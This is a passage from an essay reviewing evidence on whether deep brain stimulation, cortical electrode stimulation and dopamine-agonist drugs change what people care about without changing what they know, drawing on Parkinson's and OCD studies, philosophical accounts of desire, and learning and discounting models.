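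Parkinson's disease also changes people. Estimates of the share of patients who are apathetic range from 17% to 70%, and the disease continues to spread through the brain after surgery. Three months is rather short for this spread to make much difference, but two years is long enough. Thomson and colleagues (2020) interviewed a small group of patients and caregivers before surgery and nine months later. According to *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, the changes that affected caregivers were most pronounced when the disease had progressed, while DBS restored the personality some patients had before they fell ill. Kubu and colleagues describe a pilot study of 34 patients in which many said that Parkinson's had significantly changed their personality and relatively few said that DBS had.

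The last possible explanation is that patients are adjusting to being well. Clinicians call this the "burden of normality" and first described it in people whose epilepsy surgery had succeeded. Someone who has been ill for years has to work out again how to spend the day, and a spouse who has been their carer may no longer have an obvious role. This probably accounts for much of the distress that Schüpbach described and for the new priorities of Shahmoon's ten men. Better movement alone doesn't explain the changes, though, since Merner and colleagues found no relation between how much patients' movement had improved and how much their valued characteristics had changed.

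The evidence that deep brain stimulation directly causes psychological changes is strongest for mood, moderate for impulsivity, and weak for changes in priorities, which would matter most for claims about values. Studies of Parkinson's patients don't rule out that stimulation directly changes some people's values, but they offer little evidence that it does.

### When the change is the treatment

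Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) causes unwanted, frightening thoughts and an overpowering need to perform certain acts to relieve the fear. Surgeons have used DBS in severe cases where no other treatment helped. According to Sremic and colleagues, OCD is the only psychiatric disorder for which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved DBS, and only under a humanitarian exemption.

Acevedo, Castle and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, explain why a personality change that counts as a side effect in Parkinson's disease can be part of recovery in OCD. In Parkinson's disease, the surgeon targets circuits for movement. The patient wants his tremor treated and has no complaint about his desires, so any change in them is accidental. In OCD, the surgeon targets circuits for thought, emotion and reward,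 because the illness lies in what the patient fears and feels driven to do. One of the six OCD patients they interviewed used to be tormented by what other people thought, and now said "I just don't care about all that crap". The same remark from a Parkinson's patient might alarm the family, but this patient had the operation to achieve that kind of change.

OCD patients often say that DBS made them more themselves, whereas some Parkinson's patients say the opposite. The effect on the brain could be much the same in both cases, but the patients differ in what they agreed to and whether they approve of the result. The evidence on OCD is limited, however. *Becoming more oneself?*, which examined personality change in OCD patients, found only a few earlier case reports on the subject in psychiatric patients. All six of Acevedo's patients had responded well to treatment, on average more than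 five years after it began, but one noticed little change beyond a slight reduction in symptoms.

OCD may nevertheless suit the argument better than Parkinson's disease does. Most patients are somewhat aware that their fears are irrational, but they carry out the rituals anyway because the anxiety is unbearable. If stimulation removes the anxiety, it changes what moves them to act without their having to learn anything. Most of Acevedo's patients remembered feeling "lighter" as soon as the stimulator came on, which left little time for their beliefs to change. But Acevedo and colleagues explain the longer recovery partly by a change in how patients interpret their intrusive thoughts. Someone who no longer takes a frightening thought as a sign of real danger has changed a belief as well as a motive.

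### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) reports a change in musical taste that was unrelated to the patient's illness. "Mr. B." was 59 and had had OCD for 46 years when doctors referred him for treatment. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Over six months, which included a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, his score on the standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and started to call himself "Mr. B. II".

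The patient had never cared much about music. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, in roughly that order. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash and bought all his CDs and DVDs. He preferred the recordings from the seventies and eighties, when Cash's voice was fuller, and felt like the hero of a film when he listened to them. Years later he still hadn't tired of them. But when the stimulators ran down or switched off by accident, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

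This looks like a real change in what he cared about. Musical taste usually forms by early adulthood and then stays much the same, and his had been unusually fixed. Mantione and colleagues considered whether Cash was a new obsession and decided he wasn't, because Mr. B. enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety beforehand and was not distressed if something stopped him from listening. Liking Cash's music also doesn't require a false belief, whereas the gamblers may have overrated their chances of winning.

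Neuroskeptic (2014), in *Brain Stimulation Makes Man A Johnny Cash Fan?*, points out that this is an anecdote and that any effective treatment for OCD might have done the same. A man who has just escaped 46 years of fear might well take to a singer who suits his new idea of himself. Mantione and colleagues also raise this possibility, and Mr. B. told them that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with DBS. The return of his old taste when the battery failed is the best evidence that the stimulation itself changed his taste, but it doesn't rule out the alternative. His anxiety may have come back at the same time, and Pugh and colleagues say that such a pattern can't separate a direct effect of stimulation from the effect of relief. He may also have known that the stimulator was off, and he already believed that the music belonged with it.

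Even if stimulation caused the change, it probably did not give Mr. B. a specific preference for Johnny Cash. The stimulator had been running for months before he heard the Cash song on the radio. Stimulation may have made music in general more rewarding, and Cash happened to be what he heard. A better test would be to switch the stimulator on and off without telling Mr. B. which it was, and let him choose what to play. Even then, he might realize it was off because his anxiety returned.

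## Urges and determination evoked by electrodes in the brain

Gamblers on pramipexole may notice a change only months or years after the first dose, and by then they may also have picked up new habits and beliefs. But when surgeons stimulate an awake patient's brain with electrodes, the patient sometimes reports an urge or a feeling of determination within seconds, which leaves almost no time to learn anything that could explain it.

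### How surgeons stimulate an awake brain

Most of the evidence comes from people with epilepsy that drugs don't control. Surgeons place electrodes on or inside the brain and leave them there for several days to find where the seizures start. Before removing any tissue, they pass current between neighbouring contacts to learn what that tissue does. In tumour surgery, the patient is awake under local anaesthetic and the surgeon stimulates the exposed cortex. A typical burst delivers 50 pulses a second for a few seconds, and the patient describes anything they noticed. Surgeons choose electrode sites based on each patient's medical needs, so no study covers the brain evenly.

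A patient who expects to feel something may well report a feeling when a doctor asks. Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, a preprint on patients treated at Stanford, used four checks against this and other errors. They ran sham trials, which followed the same procedure without any current, and discarded feelings that patients also reported in those trials. They required a feeling to recur when they stimulated the same site again, and to grow stronger with a stronger current. They also excluded anything reported during a seizure or an afterdischarge, a burst of abnormal firing that outlasts the current, because the feeling might then come from tissue far from the electrode.

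Patients reported an effect from sham stimulation in only 3 of 1,837 trials. In an earlier check at the same hospital, they did so for about 7% of 159 sham stimulations, but no patient made the mistake twice, so repeating the stimulation probably removes most of these false reports. These checks cannot correct a poor description, though, and many of the feelings are hard to put into words.

### An urge to lift an elbow

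The supplementary motor area is a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere that helps prepare movements. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated 299 sites in and around it in 13 people with epilepsy, raising the current in small steps. Of the 129 sites that had any effect, most produced a visible movement. At 15 sites, in four patients, stimulation caused an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen.

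The urges were specific. One woman felt an "urge to move right thumb and index finger" at one site and an urge to lift her right elbow at another about a centimetre away. A stronger current often produced a movement, but not always the one she had felt an urge to make. At one site she first felt an urge to move her leg inward, and a slightly stronger current then rotated her shoulder. This mismatch makes it less likely that she was just noticing the start of a movement.

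Fried's patients named pictures on flash cards while the current was on, so they could usually still recognise things and speak. This tested only a small part of what they knew, but nothing suggests that the urge to lift an elbow came from a mistaken belief. If the reports are accurate, they fit the first two premises, but only for a very simple kind of caring.

The reports have two weaknesses. Fried and colleagues excluded afterdischarges but describe no sham trials, and about half of the 15 sites were in the same woman. In *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (2018), Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues found such urges to be much rarer. Of 452 stimulations in 38 patients, only two produced an urge without a movement, and more than half produced no effect. Trevisi and colleagues complain that writers on voluntary action have made far too much of Fried's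 result.

Differences in technique may explain some of the gap. Fried and colleagues found that urges often appeared only in a narrow range of current, just below the level that caused movement. Trevisi and colleagues used pulses five times as long, which deliver more charge at the same current, so they may have passed through that range without noticing, though this is only a guess. The rarity of these urges is a serious problem for anyone who wants to locate the will in this strip of cortex, but less so for the argument about caring and knowing, which needs only one good case. Still, a handful of reports without sham trials is easier to attribute to error than a common effect would be.

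### Wanting to move and believing one has moved

Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the lower parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move. Stimulation on the right side made them want to move their left hand, arm or foot, and stimulation on the left side made them want to move their lips and talk. The patients used words such as "will" and "desire" unprompted, according to Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*. Discover magazine reports that when a researcher asked a 76-year-old man whether he had moved, he replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth."

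With a stronger current in the parietal cortex, patients believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* later described a similar effect in patients who reported on a hand movement as they performed it. Stimulating either the premotor or the sensory cortex stopped the hand, but only patients with premotor stimulation failed to notice.

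The weaker parietal current fits the second premise, since the man who felt an urge to move his tongue knew that he hadn't moved it. The stronger current, applied to the same part of the brain, doesn't fit it, because patients were wrong about what they had just done. At one setting, a treatment may change only what someone wants, but at another it may also change what they believe.

It is less certain that the weaker current meets the first premise. Yong contrasts these gentle desires with the urges of Fried's patients, which he calls irrepressible, though those patients often felt an urge and didn't move. More importantly, no amount of parietal current made anyone move. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, suggests that artificial stimulation can create the feeling of an intention without sending the premotor cortex the signal it needs to act. If so, Desmurget's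 patients may have felt that they wanted to move without being inclined to do it, which is a doubtful example of caring.

Suggestion probably doesn't explain the premotor result, because a patient eager to please would be unlikely to deny a movement that everyone could see. The parietal result is less secure. At most four of the seven patients had parietal stimulation, and *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that a tumour near one of the sites may have reorganised the surrounding cortex. In that later study, magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex produced no sense of movement, but they came in much shorter bursts and mostly targeted a different part of the region, so this is not a failed replication.

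### Determination with nothing to overcome

The cingulate cortex curves along the inner surface of each hemisphere, below the supplementary motor area. In *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) stimulated the front of its middle section in two men with epilepsy. One felt his chest tighten and his heart speed up. Yong (2013) reports in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect* that this man compared the feeling to heading into a storm on the far side of a hill, or having to drive on with a flat tyre, and said it was mostly positive, "push harder, push harder". The other man felt shaky in the neck. He worried that something bad was about to happen and felt that he had to fight through it.

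This study had better controls than Fried's. Both men had these feelings every time the team stimulated the site and never on sham trials, and the effect disappeared when they stimulated 5 mm away. The effect also makes anatomical sense, because the site belongs to what many researchers call the salience network, a group of regions that respond to things that matter to a person and prepare the body to deal with them. In Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On*, William Seeley, a neurologist who wasn't involved in the study, said the men's words matched what he thought the network did.

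The men said that they felt determined, but the study has no behavioural data to show that they would have kept going longer at a hard puzzle. Quanta Magazine reports that rodents with damage to the corresponding area give up sooner when looking for food. But according to *Stimulation in the Rat Anterior Insula and Anterior Cingulate*, it was still unknown whether changing activity there would alter how long an animal persists with a task it has started.

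The feeling also seems to have included an expectation that something bad was coming. Since nothing was, a man who felt it may have been slightly wrong about his situation. The first man said "like," which suggests he knew there was no storm, so his considered beliefs were probably intact. But foreboding is partly about what will happen and partly about what to do, and the current seems to have evoked both.

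### Reward sites and self-stimulation

Research on the brain's reward sites began in the 1950s, when James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received stimulation deep in its brain. He and Peter Milner then let the rat switch on the current itself, and it worked hard to keep the current coming. According to Pallikaras and Shizgal's *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), animals press a lever most vigorously for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract that includes the fibres of the midbrain dopamine cells. They will even choose this stimulation over natural rewards.

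Electrodes mostly excite fibres other than those of dopamine cells, which are thin and need a lot of current, so this stimulation shouldn't be treated as an electrical version of what dopamine agonists do. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that the two kinds of fibre contribute to reward-seeking by separate routes. In the experiments behind their model, a drug that prolongs the action of dopamine increased rats' pursuit of electrical stimulation and of light that activated only dopamine cells, but in different ways.

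In notorious experiments from the 1950s to the 1970s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes deep in the brains of psychiatric and neurological patients and let some of them stimulate themselves by pressing buttons. In 1972 he and Charles Moan described a gay man who pressed a button more than a thousand times in one session and protested when they took the device away. They were trying to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute in the laboratory. The aim was indefensible, and it is doubtful that Heath's patients could freely refuse. The evidence is also very poor, because there was no sham stimulation, the man knew what the researchers hoped for, and the researchers themselves judged whether they had succeeded.

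Even if we take the button-pressing at face value, self-stimulation is a poor example of motives changing while knowledge stays the same. The man wanted to press the button only after learning that it produced a feeling he liked, and the rat came to want to press its lever in the same way.

Doctors now stimulate the medial forebrain bundle to treat severe depression, partly in the hope of restoring the eagerness that depressed people lose. Several teams report rapid and lasting improvement, but Pallikaras and Shizgal acknowledge that longer randomised trials have not yet shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation.

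### How often stimulation evokes a motive

Researchers tend to publish striking cases and leave out the hundreds of sites where nothing happened. Lyu and colleagues counted both, which gives a better idea of how often stimulation has an effect. Over 18 years, they stimulated 660 sites in 63 patients, in the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, a region behind it.

| What patients reported | Share of the 660 sites |
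|---|---|
| Nothing | About 64% |
| A movement or simple sensation in part of the body | 15.6% |
| A complex bodily state | 12.7% |
| Light-headedness or nausea | 3.5% |
| Spinning | 1.7% |
| Blurred vision or loss of mental focus | 0.8% |
| Something that was hard to classify | 1.5% |

Lyu and colleagues group determination with other complex states, such as floating in space and feeling detached from oneself, so it occurred at no more than 84 sites and probably at far fewer. Their data overlap with earlier publications, and their description of determination refers back to the 2013 study, so their mapping doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding. They have no category for desire. Motivational states seem to be rare in this part of the brain compared with tingles and twitches, although the study doesn't establish how rare.

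How often stimulation produces a feeling depends heavily on where the electrodes are. In roughly the area where Parvizi and colleagues worked, 71% of sites on the left and 58% on the right produced some feeling, compared with less than 10% at the back of the cingulate. A site that gives no response may still matter for motivation in ordinary life. The patients were in hospital with little to want or strive for, and Trevisi and colleagues suspect that much of the medial frontal cortex seems silent because it only matters during tasks that doctors don't test.

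Lyu and colleagues also examined why stimulating one site produced a feeling while stimulating another, at most 5 mm away, did nothing. They sent single pulses into one place and recorded the response elsewhere. Sites that produced simple sensations were strongly linked to the posterior insula, a region that represents the state of the body, while the nearby sites that produced no feeling were not. This partly supports the third premise, since the effect of the current depended on a wider circuit as well as on the tissue beside the electrode. The detailed comparison left out the complex states because they were too varied, so it may not apply to determination.

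### A motive and its object

Urgency and resolve are motivational states. An electrode might evoke such a state while the rest of the brain determines what the person feels urgent or resolved about.

The clearest example comes from *Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, in which stimulation made patients grab the examiner's finger or pen when it came into view. If it was out of reach, a patient would sit up to get closer. The stimulation made the patients want to grasp, but presumably didn't specify an object, so they reached for what the examiner presented. Three patients held back after repeated prompting, but they still felt the urge and said that their "hand wanted to move". Stimulation can therefore change an urge without changing the person's considered aims to match.

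Parvizi's first patient had no actual obstacle to overcome, and he talked about storms and flat tyres instead. These may have been what he felt determined to overcome, or only comparisons that helped him describe a determination with no object. Either way, they came from what he already knew.

Fried's patients are a partial exception, because the site of the electrode seems to have determined which limb they wanted to move. But the motor areas contain a rough map of the body, so stimulating one spot can produce an urge to move a particular part, such as the elbow. Nobody has found a similar map for other things people want, such as casinos, songs or grandchildren. A drug or a stimulator that makes people gamble may therefore work by strengthening a general pull towards reward, while the person's history and surroundings determine what they pursue. That would help explain why the same drugs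 lead different patients to different pursuits. It would also fit, but not prove, the idea that these treatments change gain.

None of these experiments produced a lasting new desire for a particular thing. Patients described what they felt during a few seconds of current. Heath and Moan tried to create such a desire, but their report is too unreliable to show that they did. Mr. B.'s lasting love of Johnny Cash comes closer, but it appeared only after months of stimulation.

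A convincing case would need a patient who came to want the same new thing whenever the current was on, in different surroundings and without knowing whether it was on. The patient would have to give something up to get it, since saying that one wants something requires no sacrifice. Researchers would also have to rule out that the patient had learned to want it, as Heath's patient learned to want the button. At the same time, they would have to check that the patient still understood its value and the downsides of pursuing it.

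Even a brief urge counts as caring, so the argument doesn't require anything more dramatic. If a woman wants to lift her elbow during stimulation and still knows that she is in a hospital bed naming pictures, her urge has changed and her knowledge probably hasn't. With sham trials and a proper test of what she knew, that could support the conclusion for brief urges, but we would learn very little from it about whether a treatment can change what someone lives for.

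## Whether dopamine drugs change values, urges, learning or self-control

A man taking pramipexole who gambles away his savings may have come to value gambling. He may also crave it against his better judgement, overrate his chances of winning, or have lost some of his ability to stop. His losses alone would not show which of these had happened. The first premise, that the treatment changed what he cares about, is true if he now values or craves gambling more than before. If he overrates his chances, the change may have started with something closer to a belief. If he only finds it harder to stop, he may care about the same things as before.

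### Three gamblers on the same drug

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and if he also wants to be rid of the craving, that is a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order desires about which desire should move us to act, and he illustrated them with three drug addicts. One hates his addiction, one is glad of it, and one has no view about it.

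The same contrast applies to gamblers. Suppose that Paul, Karim and Victor had no interest in gambling before they took pramipexole, and that each now loses €300 a week on slot machines. Paul is ashamed of the urge. He gives his bank card to his daughter, then finds an excuse to get it back. Karim has the same urge and acts on it, but has never asked himself whether he wants it to influence him. Victor thinks he spent forty years being too careful and is glad that something finally excites him. If the casino offered them a voluntary ban, Paul would accept, Karim would be indifferent and Victor would refuse.

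In Frankfurt's terms, all three have the same new first-order desire. Paul wants to act on a different desire, Victor wants to act on this one, and Karim doesn't mind which one he acts on.

Gary Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that second-order desires are just more desires, and that being about other desires doesn't make them any more the person's own. This matters here because a drug that can produce a desire to gamble could perhaps also produce a desire to be a gambler. Watson instead separated wanting something from valuing it, which means judging that it is worth having or doing. People can want things they don't value at all. In one of his examples, a mother feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. Paul wants to gamble but doesn't value it, Victor both wants to gamble and values it, and Karim wants to gamble but hasn't judged whether it is worthwhile.

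Victor is the only one whose values might have changed, and even his case is unclear. He may have valued excitement all his life and found a new source of it. He may also approve of gambling because he already does it, since judgement can shift to suit desire. To tell, we would need to know what he thought of gambling before he took the drug, and whether he still approves of it when he is calm and away from slot machines.

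*Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) describes a real patient who resembles Paul. As his dose of pramipexole rose, he adopted cats and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which distressed and confused him. It would be very odd to say that he had come to value killing cats. The paper also describes "reckless generosity", in which patients give away more than they can afford. Since most people approve of generosity, such a patient could well resemble Victor. But he may have valued generosity just as much before taking the drug, and now be unable to limit his giving.

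Watson's distinction is a problem for the argument about caring and knowing. If valuing something means judging it worthwhile, a change of values is also a change in what someone believes. The first two premises can both be true of someone whose values have changed only because knowing, as defined here, covers his situation, his acts and their consequences, but not judgements of worth. Victor could agree with Paul about the odds and the losses, and disagree only about whether the excitement is worth the money.

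### What each explanation predicts

| What the drug changes | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Values | The patient approves of the new pursuit on reflection, even when nothing is tempting him |
| Urges | Rewards move the patient more strongly, even when he knows exactly what they are worth |
| Learning | The patient overrates an option after trying it, because wins affect him more than losses |
| Restraint | The patient struggles to stop many kinds of action, including ones that bring no reward |

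More than one of these explanations could apply to the same patient. A craving might overwhelm normal self-control, and a biased memory of past wins might strengthen the craving. The experiments below mostly use points, small sums of money or pictures, and measure what people choose or how fast they respond. They don't measure whether people approve of their choices, so they provide very little evidence about values.

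### Learning from wins and losses

The usual model of learning from reward tracks a number, V, which stands for how much a person expects to gain from an option. After each outcome, the model compares the payoff, r, with V. The difference, δ = r − V, is the prediction error. V then moves part of the way towards what happened:

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much V changes after a prediction error. Researchers often use separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors because a drug might affect good and bad surprises differently.

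Suppose a bet pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. A gambler's estimate of its value, V, starts at 0, and his learning rate is 0.3 for gains and 0.1 for losses. A win raises V to 0.3. A loss on the next bet gives a prediction error of −1.3, which lowers V by only 0.13, to 0.17. V tends to rise until it reaches +0.5, where a win adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and a loss subtracts the same amount, 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. V then fluctuates around +0.5, so the gambler expects to gain about half his stake on each bet.

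More experience won't correct this, because the bias is in how the gambler learns. He would treat a bet he wins only a quarter of the time as roughly break-even, even though he loses half his stake on average.

Frank and colleagues (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, found evidence of such a bias in Parkinson's patients. In the task, which *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* describes, patients saw two Japanese characters on a screen, picked one and learned whether their choice was "correct". In the easiest pair, one character was correct 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone who picks the better character may have learned from being right when they chose it or from being wrong when they chose the other. To tell these apart, Frank and colleagues later paired each of the two with other characters. Patients on medication were better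 at choosing the character that had usually been correct, and patients off medication were better at avoiding the one that had usually been wrong.

According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of the Different Factors Affecting Adaptation and Flexibility*, dopamine peaks strengthen the striatal pathway that releases an action, and dips strengthen the one that suppresses it. Drugs that mask the dips would therefore make it harder for patients to learn from losses. Agonists may mask the dips more than levodopa does. In *Dopaminergic Medication Modulates Learning from Feedback and Error-Related Negativity in Parkinson’s Disease*, a pilot study, patients on a stable dose of agonist learned poorly from negative feedback both with and without levodopa.

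Frank and colleagues didn't select patients for having an impulse control disorder (ICD), so their result can't explain why only some patients develop one. Voon, Pessiglione and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms underlying dopamine-mediated reward bias in compulsive behaviors*, studied patients with problems such as compulsive gambling and shopping. They fitted a learning model to the patients' choices and found that agonists made these patients learn faster from gains. In the example above, this would be like a gambler's learning rate for gains rising from 0.1 to 0.3 while his rate for losses stays at 0.1.

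Other results don't fit the idea that a learning bias causes these behaviours. *Effects of Dopamine on Sensitivity to Social Bias in Parkinson's Disease* (Djamshidian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2012) compared 26 patients who had impulsive or compulsive behaviours with 27 who didn't. On medication, the impulsive patients learned more from negative feedback and less from positive feedback, and off medication they did the opposite. The task tested how emotion biases decisions, so it differed a lot from Voon's, but if a learning bias causes gambling, it should still go in the same direction in both studies. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* also found that pramipexole made no difference to how healthy volunteers learned from positive feedback, although healthy people may be less susceptible.

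Costello, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state*, pooled nine studies of learning and found no significant difference between patients with and without impulse control disorders (ICDs). The estimated difference was 0.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.73, so a fairly large impairment is still possible. The pooled figure also measures overall learning, so it could miss a bias in patients who learn unusually well from gains and unusually badly from losses, because their overall score could be average.

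Dopamine drugs can also improve learning. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration*, patients on levodopa earned far more in a learning task than patients off it. A drug could therefore improve patients' learning overall and still leave some of them too slow to learn from losses.

Even if the bias is real, it's unclear what V represents. If a gambler with V at +0.5 sincerely says that he expects to win, he has a false belief and the second premise fails. But he may be able to state the true odds even though he has learned to feel strongly drawn to the machine. In that case, biased learning is one way an urge develops, so the learning and urge explanations are compatible.

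Some evidence supports the second reading. In *Pavlovian bias in Parkinson's disease*, the researchers told patients which response to each picture would bring a reward or avoid a penalty, so the patients didn't have to learn this by trial and error. In two separate groups, more impulsive patients still showed a stronger bias towards acting when a reward was on offer. The bias might reflect learning from long before the experiment, but it didn't come from misunderstanding the rules of the task.

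### Waiting for a larger reward

Most people prefer a reward now to the same reward later. Béreau and colleagues give the standard formula for how far a delay reduces a reward's value:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, A is its size, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose someone can have €5 today or €20 in 180 days. If k is 0.01 per day, the €20 is worth 20 ÷ 2.8, or about €7.14, so they wait. If k is 0.05, it is worth 20 ÷ 10, or €2, so they take the €5. If k were about 0.017, they would be indifferent.

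Someone who chooses the €5 may still value their future. Suppose we move both payments back by 180 days, so that the choice is between €5 in 180 days and €20 in 360. For someone with k at 0.05, these are now worth €0.50 and about €1.05, so they prefer to wait for the €20, but they will change their mind when the €5 is close enough. Paul might show this pattern, planning on Monday to save his money and spending it on Friday. Steeper discounting could therefore reflect a change in values, a stronger urge for whatever is available now, or weaker self-control.

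Housden and colleagues (2010) found that Parkinson's patients with impulsive and compulsive behaviours discounted delayed rewards more steeply but learned about rewards normally. Their normal learning counts against the view that biased learning causes most impulse control disorders.

Voon's group linked the impatience more directly to the drugs in a discounting study that Béreau and colleagues review. Patients waited between 7 and 28 seconds and received the rewards during the task, whereas many experiments only ask about hypothetical sums. Patients with ICDs discounted delayed rewards more steeply when they were taking an agonist, but medication made no difference to patients without ICDs. Béreau and colleagues also cite a study, however, in which Parkinson's patients without an ICD discounted steeply over delays as long as six months. Impatience seems fairly common in Parkinson's disease,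 and many impatient patients never gamble.

In *Behavioral and Neuroanatomical Account of Impulsivity in Parkinson's Disease*, Hlavatá, Linhartová and colleagues (2020) compared delay discounting in 15 patients with impulse control disorders (ICDs), 22 patients without and 36 healthy people, using delayed rewards of about €40 and €980. They found no significant difference between the groups. If anything, the patients with ICDs were slightly more willing to wait than those without.

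Zhuang, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Aberrant striatal firing mediates impulsive decision-making in a mouse model*, tested pramipexole in mice. They used a toxin to destroy some of the dopamine fibres in the striatum, which gave the mice mild movement problems. The mice then chose between a small immediate reward and a larger one after 0, 3, 6 or 9 seconds. On pramipexole, 31 of these parkinsonian mice chose the larger reward less often than before, while 16 healthy mice on the same dose chose much as they had without it.

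Parkinsonian mice given pramipexole chose the larger reward less often, even when it came without delay, so impatience alone cannot explain their choices. Zhuang and colleagues fitted each mouse's choices with a discounting formula that included sensitivity to reward size (A) and the rate at which delay reduces a reward's value (k). Pramipexole lowered A and raised k. After 48 hours without the drug, A had recovered but k was still high, so these were probably two separate effects.

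The fall in A is hard to explain if the drug only makes rewards more attractive, because a mouse that wants food more should presumably want the larger portion. The mice hadn't lost interest in the task, since they skipped few trials and chose the small reward more quickly than before. But they may have stopped using what they had learned about the options. Before the drug, a mouse's response speed depended on which reward it was about to get, but on pramipexole it no longer did. Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the mice's behavior was less goal-directed. If so, the drug may have affected how the mice used their knowledge as well as what they wanted.

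Zhuang and colleagues also made the mice choose impulsively without any dopamine drug, either by exciting the striatal cells that promote actions or by quieting the cells that suppress them. This suggests an imbalance between these two groups of cells is enough to cause impulsive choice. An experimental drug that activates D1 receptors also made parkinsonian mice less patient, which is another reason not to assume tavapadon is free of this risk.

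According to Scanferla and Djamshidian, hypersexual patients were willing to wait longer than others for erotic pictures. This counts against impatience as a general explanation, because patients whose drug made them impatient about everything should have taken whatever they could see soonest. Their behaviour makes more sense if they particularly wanted the pictures, since people will usually wait longer for something they want more.

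### How strongly rewards move people

The clearest test for stronger urges is to tell people what they can win and see how much it affects them. Costello and colleagues pooled studies that told participants the rewards, drawbacks and odds of each option. When the same patients were tested on and off their medication, reward influenced their choices more on medication, by 0.57 standard deviations. They also responded faster or more forcefully for rewards, by 0.36 standard deviations. These are probably effects on motivation, since the patients didn't have to learn what the options were worth. However, the results come from Parkinson's patients in general, and the drugs may only have brought a weakened response to reward back towards normal.

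*Dopamine and reward hypersensitivity in Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorder* (Drew, Muhammed and colleagues, 2020) looked for an excessive response to reward in patients with ICDs. In each of 270 trials, a recorded voice announced a maximum prize of 0p, 10p or 50p. A disc then appeared on the left or right of the screen, and the faster the person looked at it, the more of the money they got. The program adjusted the payments to each person's recent speed so that slower patients didn't earn less. Because people's pupils widen when they expect a reward, the researchers measured reward sensitivity as the difference in pupil widening between 50p and 0p trials.

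The study included 23 patients with a current or past impulse control disorder (ICD), 26 patients without one and 31 healthy people. Both groups of patients did the task once on their usual medication and once after missing their morning dose, about 14 hours after their last dose. Among patients without ICDs, the prospect of 50p had much less effect off medication than on it. Among patients with ICDs, it had a clear effect both on and off medication, with no significant difference between the two.

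Patients with impulse control disorders (ICDs) are more accurately described as keeping a normal response to reward when other patients lose theirs than as hypersensitive, the term Drew and colleagues use. They didn't respond significantly more than healthy people, and on medication they didn't respond significantly more than other patients. The only group that differed from healthy people was the patients without ICDs when they were off medication, and they responded less.

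This doesn't rule out stronger urges in daily life, since a man who cares very little about 50p may still care a great deal about a jackpot. The overnight break may also have been too short to clear the agonists, since patients with ICDs who were still taking one had larger responses off medication than those on levodopa alone. But the main result held when Drew and colleagues left out the patients with ICDs who were taking agonists, so leftover drug can't be the whole explanation.

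Four or five years later, the team contacted 24 patients who had done the task before they had any ICD, and 14 of them had since developed at least some impulsive behaviour. Averaged over both sessions, these 14 had responded more to reward than the other ten (P = 0.032). For the on-medication session alone, Drew and colleagues report a P value of 0.007, but their test statistic (t = 1.83) corresponds to about 0.08, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The follow-up is small, but it suggests that a strong response to reward may precede the behaviour and not only result from it.

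The patients with impulse control disorders were also more apathetic. On a standard interview, 78% had at least borderline apathy, compared with 46% of the other patients, and they scored worse on starting activities. Someone can evidently lack drive in most of life and still pursue one or two things compulsively, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the drugs strengthen every desire equally.

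*Inhibitory framing in hypersexual patients with Parkinson's disease*, a pilot study of 20 patients, found something similar using sexual pictures, a reward closer to the patients' problem. Brain regions involved in sexual desire responded more strongly to these pictures in hypersexual patients than in others, but medication again made no relevant difference. Both studies are better evidence of how affected patients differ from other patients than of what a dose of the drug does to them. The stronger responses could be a trait that made these patients vulnerable, or a lasting effect of years of treatment.

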